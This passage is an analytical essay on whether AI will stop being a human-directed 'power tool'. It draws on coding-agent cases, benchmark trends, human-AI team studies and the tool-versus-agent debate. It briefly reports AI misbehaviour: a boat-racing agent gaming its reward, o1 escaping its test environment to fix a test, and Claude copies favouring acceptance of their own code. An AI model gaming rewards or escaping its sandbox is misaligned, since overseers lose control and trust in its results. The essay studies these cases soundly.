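# Whether advancing AI will stop being a power tool, and how to tell in advance

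## Language models, and the view that they are power tools

The power-tool view of artificial intelligence (AI) is that AI multiplies the work of a skilled person, who still sets the goal, guides the work and checks the result. The comparison comes from programmers. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog a comment about Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software on request. The commenter, mrmincent on the forum Hacker News, compared the change to woodworkers moving from hand tools to power tools. The woodworker still needs to know the basics, but is now "throwing heaps of wood through the tablesaw" instead of chiselling, which increases both output and the chance of losing a finger. In the same month Willison (2025) wrote that giving up programming because of large language models, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT, would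 be like giving up carpentry because someone had invented the table saw.

This described 2025 pretty well, and Willison explained why a day later. He divided a programmer's job into finding a problem that code can solve, solving it, and confirming that the solution works. He thought a better model might one day do all of the second part, but that people would keep doing the first and third, which already made up about 80% of his own work. Osmani (2026), in *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026*, similarly reported that Claude Code had by then written about 90% of its own code, but that in his year of projects good results had still taken skill, structure and critical thinking.

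A case from March 2026 shows how well this arrangement can work. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, wanted to speed up Liquid, software that hundreds of programmers had been improving for twenty years. According to Willison, Lütke wrote a file of instructions and a script that ran the tests and measured the speed, then set a coding model to work. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on its benchmarks. Lütke chose the goal, and 974 existing tests checked the result. But the model came up with the ideas to try, which used to be a good part of "guiding the work".

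The comparison with power tools starts to weaken here. A table saw doesn't improve with age, and nobody has had to ask whether next year's saw will decide what furniture to make. In July 2025, Willison claimed that models needed someone to find and define problems, and still would "no matter how good these things get". That is a strong forecast, and judging it takes some idea of how the models work and how they have been changing.

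### From predicting text to doing work

A language model is a computer program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times.

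The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet, and keep shifting the parameters in whatever direction would have made the real next token more probable. What they are pushing down is the model's average prediction error, or loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability that the model gave to each token xₜ after seeing the ones before it. A model that always gives the true token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one eighth has a loss of 2.08. Nobody programs in grammar or the rules of chess. The model learns them, to the extent it does, because they help it predict the next token. This is why the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted in October 2025, said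 that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because evolution shaped brains while these systems come from imitating what people have put online.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more, and a scaling law is a formula for how. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. Researchers train a range of smaller models and fit E, A, B, α and β to the results. Suppose α comes out at 0.3. Then a model ten times larger has half the error in the middle term, and the next halving costs another factor of ten. This is useful to know before spending a fortune on a training run, and it accounts for a good deal of the industry's confidence in building bigger models.

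But loss is an average over every kind of text, and no term in the formula stands for writing a working program or finding the hole in a proof. Researchers have long argued about how well loss predicts such abilities, and much of the argument concerns "emergent" abilities, which seem to be missing in small models and present in large ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from the foundation's first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Pretraining on an ever larger scale was the dominant approach from 2019 to 2024, but it barely improved scores, and models with pretraining alone still did poorly in March 2026. Scores rose when developers got models to reason at length before answering, an improvement that no curve of pretraining loss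 had predicted.

Much of that reasoning came from reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Karpathy, again in Willison's collection, said that this works only if the model can start the task over and make many attempts efficiently, and if an automatic process can score them. Code that has to pass tests and mathematics problems with checkable answers both qualify. Training on these verifiable tasks became a major new stage of model-building in 2025. Models trained this way learned to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches, strategies that Karpathy described as arising spontaneously.

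The method is hard to apply when results can't be scored easily or soon. The quality of an essay is hard to score, and it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was the right one. Karpathy gave this difficulty as one reason why the same company could offer a voice assistant that fumbled silly questions and a coding model that spent an hour competently restructuring a large program. His other reason was that businesses pay more for code, so more of the staff work on it. The contrast is a little unfair because, as Willison pointed out, the voice assistant ran on a much older model, but the point about scoring doesn't depend on that comparison.

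Running a model in a loop turns it into an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using software tools. At each step, the model reads the goal and the record so far, then writes a command, perhaps to search some files or run a program. Ordinary software, often called a harness, carries out the command and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. Willison (2025) noticed early that a model can use brute force on any problem that a person can reduce to such a loop inside a sealed-off computer. The human skill shifts to picking the problem, supplying the tools and defining success.

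Karpathy meant something more demanding, an agent you could hire like an employee or an intern. In October 2025 he said that such agents did not work and that fixing them would take about a decade. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". These statements don't quite contradict each other, because coding agents mostly don't learn on the job the way an employee does. But in October he had also found coding agents unhelpful on a project of his own, so his view of them reversed in about four months.

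### Where things stood in December 2026

By the end of 2026 models were doing most of the middle part of Willison's three-part job, at least where someone can check the result. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives its latest results, published in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month Anthropic told investors, in a video that Willison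 (2026) transcribed, that its model Mythos had got Claude running on a new family of chips in three days "with basically no human intervention". Such a move used to take dozens of engineers several months. A company seeking investment will pick its best example, and it was people at Anthropic who decided to use the new chips.

The fastest change was on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other or with humans. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is the successor to the grid puzzles and consists of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, humans could solve every game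 and the best AI systems scored below 1%.

But six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100% in November, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A good score also no longer requires a giant data centre. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran an openly available model on a single graphics card with no internet connection and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of a parallel competition.

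The thirty-point gap between the two harnesses comes from memory. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it has written for itself, while the adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the same point about an older model in July. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the software around it, and a sudden rise can come from either. The scoring is also generous in that it counts moves in the game but not the thinking between them, and GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard harness cost about $26,000. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, called the result impressive but no proof of general intelligence, and expected trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world. These caveats are fair, but even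 on the lower set of figures, scores rose more than sixty points in half a year on a test built around exploring and finding one's own goal, which power tools do not do.

Marcus's suspicion about open-ended work has some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's November tests, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So people still have a clear lead in judgement, which is most of what is left to them on the power-tool view.

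That lead is not fixed either. In September 2026 Willison told a conference audience that making a game fun still seemed to be a human job. Then he told Claude Opus 5.5, a model only days old at the time of the talk, that his strategy game was not fun enough. Willison (2026) wrote in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that the model spent twelve hours playtesting and rebalancing the game, which went from boring to "deeply entertaining" overnight. He also wrote that the newest Claude could build any software he could imagine and clearly describe. He still did the imagining and describing, and he had noticed that the game was dull. In that sense his July 2025 forecast still holds, though it leaves the person much less to do.

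The change also came with little warning. According to Willison's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), the models of November 2025 were only incrementally better than the ones before them, but they happened to cross "an invisible line", and coding agents that had often made mistakes became reliable enough for daily use. In *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer with almost four decades of experience recalls writing a last line of code by hand around that time, without knowing it was the last. In January, when he already had the new agents, Willison made predictions for 2026 that looked "pretty unambitious" to him by September.

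Whether a model is a power tool depends on who chose the goal and who can tell whether the result is any good. A model that does a week's worth of work without help might therefore still be a tool, and one that works for ten minutes might not be. Fast progress on checkable tasks could also continue for years without extending to other tasks, so a score that rises from 1% to 100% within a year doesn't show that human direction is about to end. If models will eventually stop being power tools, the people building them would want to know beforehand, and the question is what evidence, if any, would let them find out in time.

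## What makes something a tool, and when the word stops fitting

People who disagree about whether AI is a tool often agree about what it can do but define the word differently. Jon Dron, who studies learning and technology at Athabasca University in Canada, defines it more carefully than most in *Just a metatool?*. He calls something a tool when a person uses it to act on something else. A dish sponge fits this definition, but Dron calls a dishwasher an appliance because the machine organises the washing and the person only loads it. Power tools do some of the work on their own, but someone still has to steer them.

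By this definition, generative AI isn't a tool either. The user supplies the prompt and the AI works out how to respond, much as a shepherd uses commands and treats and the sheepdog works out how to move the sheep. Dron suggests the word "metatool" for a system that uses tools on our behalf.

This is a sensible way to sort objects, but nobody is afraid of dishwashers. People who ask whether AI will stop being a power tool have more in mind than who organises the work. The power-tool view combines at least five conditions, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

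1. A person sets the goal.
2. A person can check the result more cheaply than they could produce it.
3. The person and the system together do better than the system alone.
4. The system has no aims that cut against its user's.
5. The system does not improve itself without people.

A table saw meets all five conditions. The carpenter decides what to build, a tape measure shows whether the boards are right, and a saw left alone cuts nothing. A dishwasher fails the third condition because, once the door is shut, a person can only get in the way. That failure is harmless, since anyone can see whether a plate is clean and the machine isn't pursuing anything else. A system that does better without people, on work they can't check and with aims they don't share, would be much worse.

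A system can serve aims contrary to its user's without having a mind. Dron points out that Amazon's search could find exactly what a shopper wants, but its design favours what Amazon would like to sell. The search is therefore more plausibly Amazon's tool than the shopper's.

### Chess, Bun and the Riemann hypothesis

In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, traces how the person's share of the work shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were leaving most of the play to the program, but they still won many games by choosing well among the moves it suggested. Around 2007, the human partner became a liability. Teams increasingly won because the person on the other side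 made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a misclick. By then, people mostly just prepared openings.

If Gwern's rough date is right, people stayed useful as partners for about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The other conditions have changed less, and a modern chess engine is a safe appliance. People still decide to play, and anyone can see who won, although checking a single move takes a human at least as much effort as finding it takes the engine.

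The port of Bun is a harder case. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic and was tired of crashes and memory leaks that came from managing memory by hand in the programming language Zig. Another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he moved all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. He estimates the job would have taken three engineers about a year. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices.

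Before the rewrite, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A trial on 3 of the 1,448 files followed. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust, two more looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. About two minutes into the full run, the copies started undoing each other's work with version-control commands, so Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid them. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once. When something went wrong, Sumner's rule was to fix the process that wrote the code rather than the code itself.

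Nobody can read a million new lines in 11 days, but Bun already had a test suite that made checking the code far less work than writing it. The suite was written in a third language, so it worked on both versions, and it makes over a million individual checks on each operating system. The new Bun passed on every platform, and Sumner made sure that no tests had been skipped or deleted. The tests still missed some problems, and users ran into 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now didn't. One occurred because Bun's code carried out a necessary step inside a safety check that Rust leaves out of finished programs to save time. The step was left out too, while the developers' own builds kept working.

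Sumner also ran into a mild version of contrary aims. He found that the copy of Claude that wrote some code "wants the code to get accepted", as human programmers do. So the reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught bugs in code that compiled cleanly and looked plausible. The problem is manageable as long as the reviewers don't share the writer's blind spots, which is less certain when both are the same model.

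Sumner himself certainly seems to have added something, and Willison called the port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". But nobody ran Claude on the same job without him, so this case is not a direct test of the third condition.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises the same doubt. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had hoped to work on the problem since he was a student, so the goal was his. By his own account, he also found the approach, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. Claude then outpaced him, partly in areas of number theory where he had little expertise. Anthropic had described an earlier attempt in August 2026, in which Claude was given the same problem and couldn't solve it, but produced a different new result. That suggests Alpöge's guidance mattered, though the comparison is imperfect because the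 models changed quickly in those months. The earlier attempt also shows that a person can set the goal and get a result nobody asked for.

Checking the proof took little effort. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel verifies every step. The proof ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own machine checks, including one with a second, independently written kernel, finished without errors the day after the announcement. A mathematician needs only to read the statements of the five theorems, confirm that they mean what they should, and trust the kernels. Within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

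Understanding it is much slower. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Alpöge announced the result before he had mastered all the mathematics around it. So "a person can check the result" now covers both knowing that an answer is right and knowing why, which used to go together.

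| | A person sets the goal | Checking is cheaper than producing | The pair beats the system alone | No contrary aims | No self-improvement without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table saw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dishwasher | Yes | Yes | Only for loading | Yes | Yes |
| Chess engine | Yes | For the game, not for a move | Not since about 2007 | Yes | Yes |
| Port of Bun | Yes | Yes, thanks to the tests | Probably | Mostly | Yes |
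| Riemann proof | Yes | For truth, not for understanding | Probably | As far as anyone knows | Yes |

In September 2026, after AI helped with a major result on the equations of fluid motion, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", Scientific American reported. If mathematics followed the same course as chess, mathematicians would remain useful partners to AI for some years. But one precedent is weak evidence for how many years, and mathematics, unlike chess, has no fixed starting position from which to prepare openings.

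### Whether the person still adds anything

There is better evidence than single cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Most of the systems were older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. To compare different tasks, they converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' g:

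g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average score of people working with AI, and M₂ is the average score of the people or the AI alone, whichever was higher. Dividing by s, the spread of the scores, puts every experiment on the same scale, and J, a factor slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. A positive g means that people working with AI scored higher on average than either did alone.

The average was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), meaning that pairs typically did worse than their stronger member would have alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair lands at about the 41st percentile of the stronger member's solo performance. The pairs beat people working without AI by 0.64. A person can therefore be right that the AI helps them even when the AI would do better alone.

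What mattered most was who was stronger to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, pairs gained 0.46 over the better of the two. Where the AI was better, they lost 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments show why. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the pair 69%. That is the score one would expect if people ignored the AI at random in about two cases out of nine:

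(7/9 × 73%) + (2/9 × 55%) = 69%

In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. Choosing at random between the AI's answers and their own would not have raised people's accuracy above 81%, so they must have known, at least some of the time, when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to defer. On this account, the third condition depends heavily on the second, because a person who can't tell a good answer from a bad one adds noise.

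Those were mostly older systems, so language models might have made better partners. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI, using an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. Pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so this doesn't prove that pairs are getting worse, but there is no sign that the problem is going away.

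AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for the new analysis, and the three authors checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments must have used models much weaker than those of late 2026. As models get stronger, the AI alone should outperform the person on more tasks, and the earlier pairs lost most on tasks of that kind.

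But these results apply to some ways of working together better than others. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input on a question and the person made the final decision. Sumner set the goal, arranged the tests and watched for trouble while Claude wrote the Rust, so he never had to choose between his own line and Claude's. Only three of the older experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their average result was slightly positive, but with so few results it could easily have been chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI was stronger alone. That finding is exploratory, and tasks that are easy to divide may also differ in other ways.

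Results also varied by task. In the earlier experiments, pairs did worst when choosing from a fixed list of options (−0.27). They did somewhat better than either member alone when creating something such as a text or an image (+0.19), though the gain was too small to rule out chance. Willison's strategy game, which he noticed was dull and Claude made fun, is an example of creative work. Neither analysis covers work that a person and an AI can do only together. The evidence is therefore strongest against having a person approve each answer from a system that is better at the task, which is what many people picture when they hear that a human will stay "in the loop".

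### Why tools tend to become agents

The idea of deliberately keeping AI a tool is older than language models. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and lets a driver who dislikes it ask for another.

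Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that differ in one step. Both first calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, given the data. The tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while the agent carries it out. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the action can choose to leave the action out. Karnofsky thought people should by default picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human range of abilities, as a tool, and that a tool would be far safer than an agent.

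According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that such a tool would not be trivial to build and was not obviously how AGI would or should develop. *Tools want to become agents* raises another objection. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to put the AI in charge.

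Gwern made the fuller case, and the economic half of it rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process. Let h be the share of the time that a person takes, and let the machine's part become s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person accounts for a tenth of the time a task takes, making the machine ten times faster makes the whole task 5.3 times faster, and making it a hundred times faster makes the task only 9.2 times faster. However fast the machine gets, the speedup stays below ten, or below two if the person accounts for half the time. Machines get faster and people mostly don't, so keeping a person in each step sacrifices more speed as machines improve. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. Law, custom and fear of disasters may slow the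 removal of people, but the pressure to remove them is always there.

The formula allows h to be small without being zero. Someone who sets a goal on Monday and examines the test results on Friday doesn't slow the machine down much. Competition first eliminates human approval of each step, the arrangement that did badly in the experiments. Setting the goal takes so little time that speed alone is no reason to hand it over to the machine.

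Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always act like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience it should never do worse. It can also do things that help it learn, such as choosing which data to study, running an experiment or deciding how long to think. Similarly, a medical trial that adapts to early results can often stop with a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs.

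This half of Gwern's argument looked doubtful while models got most of their ability from pretraining, in which the model chooses nothing. The later gains from reinforcement learning and the rise of agents suggest that Gwern was broadly right about the direction, though developers added agency to models that were already very capable predictors.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, offered a third picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as a large collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time, as opposed to an agent with open-ended goals and no time limit. Agents could exist in this world, but as one product among many, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves" (Drexler, quoted in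 the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI services*).

Drexler's picture suggests many specialised systems, but developers have instead built a handful of general models that write code, prove theorems and answer everyday questions. The port of Bun was still a bounded service in almost every respect, with a defined result, a budget and a clear end. But these limits came from the task and the software around the model, so anyone with access to the same model could run it without them.

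### Choosing to keep AI a tool

Some people think the whole debate rests on a confusion. Anoush Margaryan wrote *AI is not an agent* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, in reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had called AI an agent that might take power away from us. Margaryan distinguishes three ways of seeing AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and rejects the first two. On her account, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and reflects on and adjusts what it does, which machines can't do. She also argues that calling AI an agent draws attention away from the people who design and control it.

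The Amazon example supports that last point. But an argument about intention doesn't settle whether AI will remain a tool. A chess engine has no intentions in Margaryan's sense, and it needs no human partner. A system wouldn't need an inner life to produce results that nobody can check or to help build its successor. Margaryan also writes that AI "should remain firmly under human control", but this is a policy, which would hardly need stating if control followed from what AI is.

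Andrej Karpathy treated the matter as one of degree. In a talk in June 2025, he argued that software should have an "autonomy slider" that users adjust to the task. At the lowest setting, a coding program completes the current line. At higher settings it changes a whole file, and at the highest it works through an entire project by itself. Users should allow only as much autonomy as they can keep up with checking. Karpathy had trouble with coding agents in October 2025 that gives a reason to keep the setting low for unusual work. As Willison quoted him, the agents kept misunderstanding his project because they remembered how everyone else did things. The slider also describes fairly well how Sumner worked a year later, at a much higher setting. But it helps only if somebody is willing to lower the setting when competitors don't.

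Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, accepts that market incentives lead developers away from building tools, and concludes that governments have to counter them. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. He argues that a system can safely have one of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence), or two with great care, but that nobody should build one that has all three at or above the level of the best humans. He proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, backed by features built into the chips, and strict liability for anyone who combines all three properties.

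A tool in this sense can still be dangerous. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw, not a pet tiger. He wants people to be centrally involved in what a system does. Where it acts by itself, he wants a quantitative guarantee, meaning a probability for a given failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers publish such numbers for other safety-critical machines, but nobody can yet produce them for a large language model. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs about programs will one day provide them. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, but he thinks the delay is worthwhile because humanity could still build AGI later, once it knew how to do so safely.

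When Aguirre wrote this in March 2025, he could say that general systems needed constant human oversight. Sixty-four copies of Claude working around the clock on a goal one man set them are much closer to the combination he wants to prevent. This makes his warning more pressing, but it also makes his proposal harder to carry out, because people would have to give up systems that already do useful work.

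Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the word "tool" is itself a danger. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he gave at a conference in October 2025, he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He imagined a factory where a hammer comes off the line and says it is a hammer. Anthropic's tests of its newest model at the time had found more signs that it recognised its own situation. Clark was worried about complicated behaviour that AI's makers could neither fully explain nor predict, and he said his view did not depend on whether AI is conscious.

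Clark's best example comes from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI, where he then worked, trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat never finished the race. It circled in the middle of the course, repeatedly hitting the same targets and setting itself on fire, because that scored more. Clark argued that a language model trained to satisfy some imperfect measure of helpfulness presents the same problem. The boat had no forethought in Margaryan's sense, but it still acted contrary to what its makers wanted. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds a case from 2024, when OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. It was pursuing the goal the testers had set, but by a method they had not expected.

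Neither case shows a model with settled ambitions, and "creature" suggests more than Clark's evidence can support. A company that sells AI might also gain from having people believe that its product is nearly alive. Clark's claim about self-improvement was better supported. A few years earlier, he said, AI had been useless for developing AI. Then it sped programmers up slightly, and by the time of the speech it was improving "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency". He asked where things would be in another year or two. Seven months after the speech, an unreleased Claude was rewriting Bun, the software that Claude Code runs on, although Sumner had asked for the work and merged it himself.

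## Does rapid progress mean an end game is near?

Clark left open where AI would be in another year or two, but many people think the answer is obvious. Within a few years, AI went from useless to helpful for AI development, and in 2026 it did in eleven days a job that would have taken three engineers a year. They conclude that at this rate AI will soon need no human help. People often call that stage the "end game".

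Writers use "end game" to mean the arrival of AGI, or of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), or a "singularity" after which nobody can predict anything, or the last few years in which a programmer can find a job. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) compared this loose usage to sailing for Hawaii. From far off, one name for all the islands is enough, but a crew about to land needs to tell them apart. Narayanan thinks that building its own successor, thinking like a person, transforming the economy and surpassing human abilities are separate milestones for AI, and that reaching one would not automatically bring the others.

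For the power-tool view, the most important meaning of "end game" is a period in which both AI does most of the work of improving AI and human choices about AI become hard to reverse. Either can happen without the other. A company could leave nearly all its research to AI and still be able to stop the next day. An army could come to depend on AI too heavily to go back, even while people still did all the research.

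### Five premises

To get from fast progress to an end game, someone has to believe at least five things:

1. Measured ability is rising fast.
2. The rise will continue.
3. What the tests measure includes what matters.
4. Systems with those abilities no longer need people.
5. All this happens faster than institutions can adjust.

Rapid progress supports only the first claim. The progress itself is not in doubt. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose more than sixty points in half a year. But these figures measure past performance on tests. Even faster gains would not show whether the trends will last or what the tests leave out, and there is separate evidence on both questions.

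Chess shows why rapid progress doesn't necessarily mean an end game is near. Someone watching chess programs' ratings in 1990 could have correctly predicted that the programs would beat every human player and eventually play as well without human partners as with them. But that person would still have been wrong to expect an end game, because the ratings measured only skill at chess.

Speed also supports the last premise, but only if AI is quickly taking over actual work, since that is what would leave institutions less time to adapt. Test scores can rise sharply without any hospital changing how it admits patients.

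It helps to try some numbers, even invented ones. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

so a person who finds every step likely should still bet against the conclusion. Treating the first premise as certain, which is about right, raises the figure to 41%. For better than even odds on all five, each would need a chance of about 87%.

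But the premises aren't independent, because the same facts about AI bear on several of them. Suppose it is a coin toss whether skills that models learn on checkable tasks carry over well to everything else. If they do, each premise has a 95% chance, and if they don't, each has 65%. Every premise still comes out at 80% overall, but the chance that all five hold is now

½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.44

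Shared causes like this make the conclusion more likely than the product of the premises' probabilities, though never more likely than the weakest premise. Other links between the premises make the conclusion less likely. If AI visibly starts to replace people, governments may stop delaying, and institutions would then adjust faster just when it matters. Shared causes probably have the larger effect, so 33% is too low for someone who gives each premise an 80% probability.

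The five premises are more useful for locating disagreements than for forecasting. Almost nobody disputes that measured ability is rising fast, and the best-known critics of the argument mostly attack the last two premises. The product is not a forecast, because anyone can lower it by splitting the argument into more steps, and an end game might not need all five premises. For instance, if it begins inside an AI company, how quickly hospitals adjust may not matter.

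### Good's machine and Amodei's exponential

One version of the argument assumes less. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

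Good's argument doesn't rely on any trend and would be just as sound if the machine took three centuries to build, so nobody can get a date from it. But it makes the other premises easier to satisfy. If skill at designing AI is enough to start the loop of self-improvement, tests don't need to cover nursing or diplomacy. The argument is weak where it assumes that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the explosion going, because the next one may also require more chips, more electricity and slow experiments.

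Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if the exponential growth in AI's abilities continues, AI will overtake people at practically every task within "a few years" at most. (Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, as METR's doublings do.) Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered the essay on 26 January 2026. As evidence, Amodei said that three years earlier AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, while some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were now handing it almost all their coding. He thought even this forecast was probably too cautious, because AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on its successors. In one or two years, he wrote, a generation of AI might build the next by itself.

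The two arguments are stronger together, because the exponential only has to last until AI is good enough at AI research for Good's loop to start, not until AI can do everything. Someone who expects current trends to hold for two more years, but not for ten, can still expect an end game.

Amodei writes that AI gets predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill "we are able to measure", but he draws a conclusion about essentially everything without explaining that step. He does acknowledge that the trend may not continue and that very powerful AI could be considerably further away. Some of his confidence comes from watching the work inside Anthropic, where he has better information than most of his critics but also a large stake in being right.

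### The slow route from invention to use

Even if Amodei is right about what AI will be able to do, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, expect delays in moving it from the laboratory into use. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They see AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and theirs is probably the most developed defence of the power-tool view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their argument that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, and that a long chain of causes lies between the two.

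The chain begins with invention, which means new methods such as language models. Next is innovation, which turns the methods into products. Then individuals and firms adopt the products, and finally the technology diffuses, which means that organisations, habits and laws change around it. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, list measures and speed limits along the way, using software as the example:

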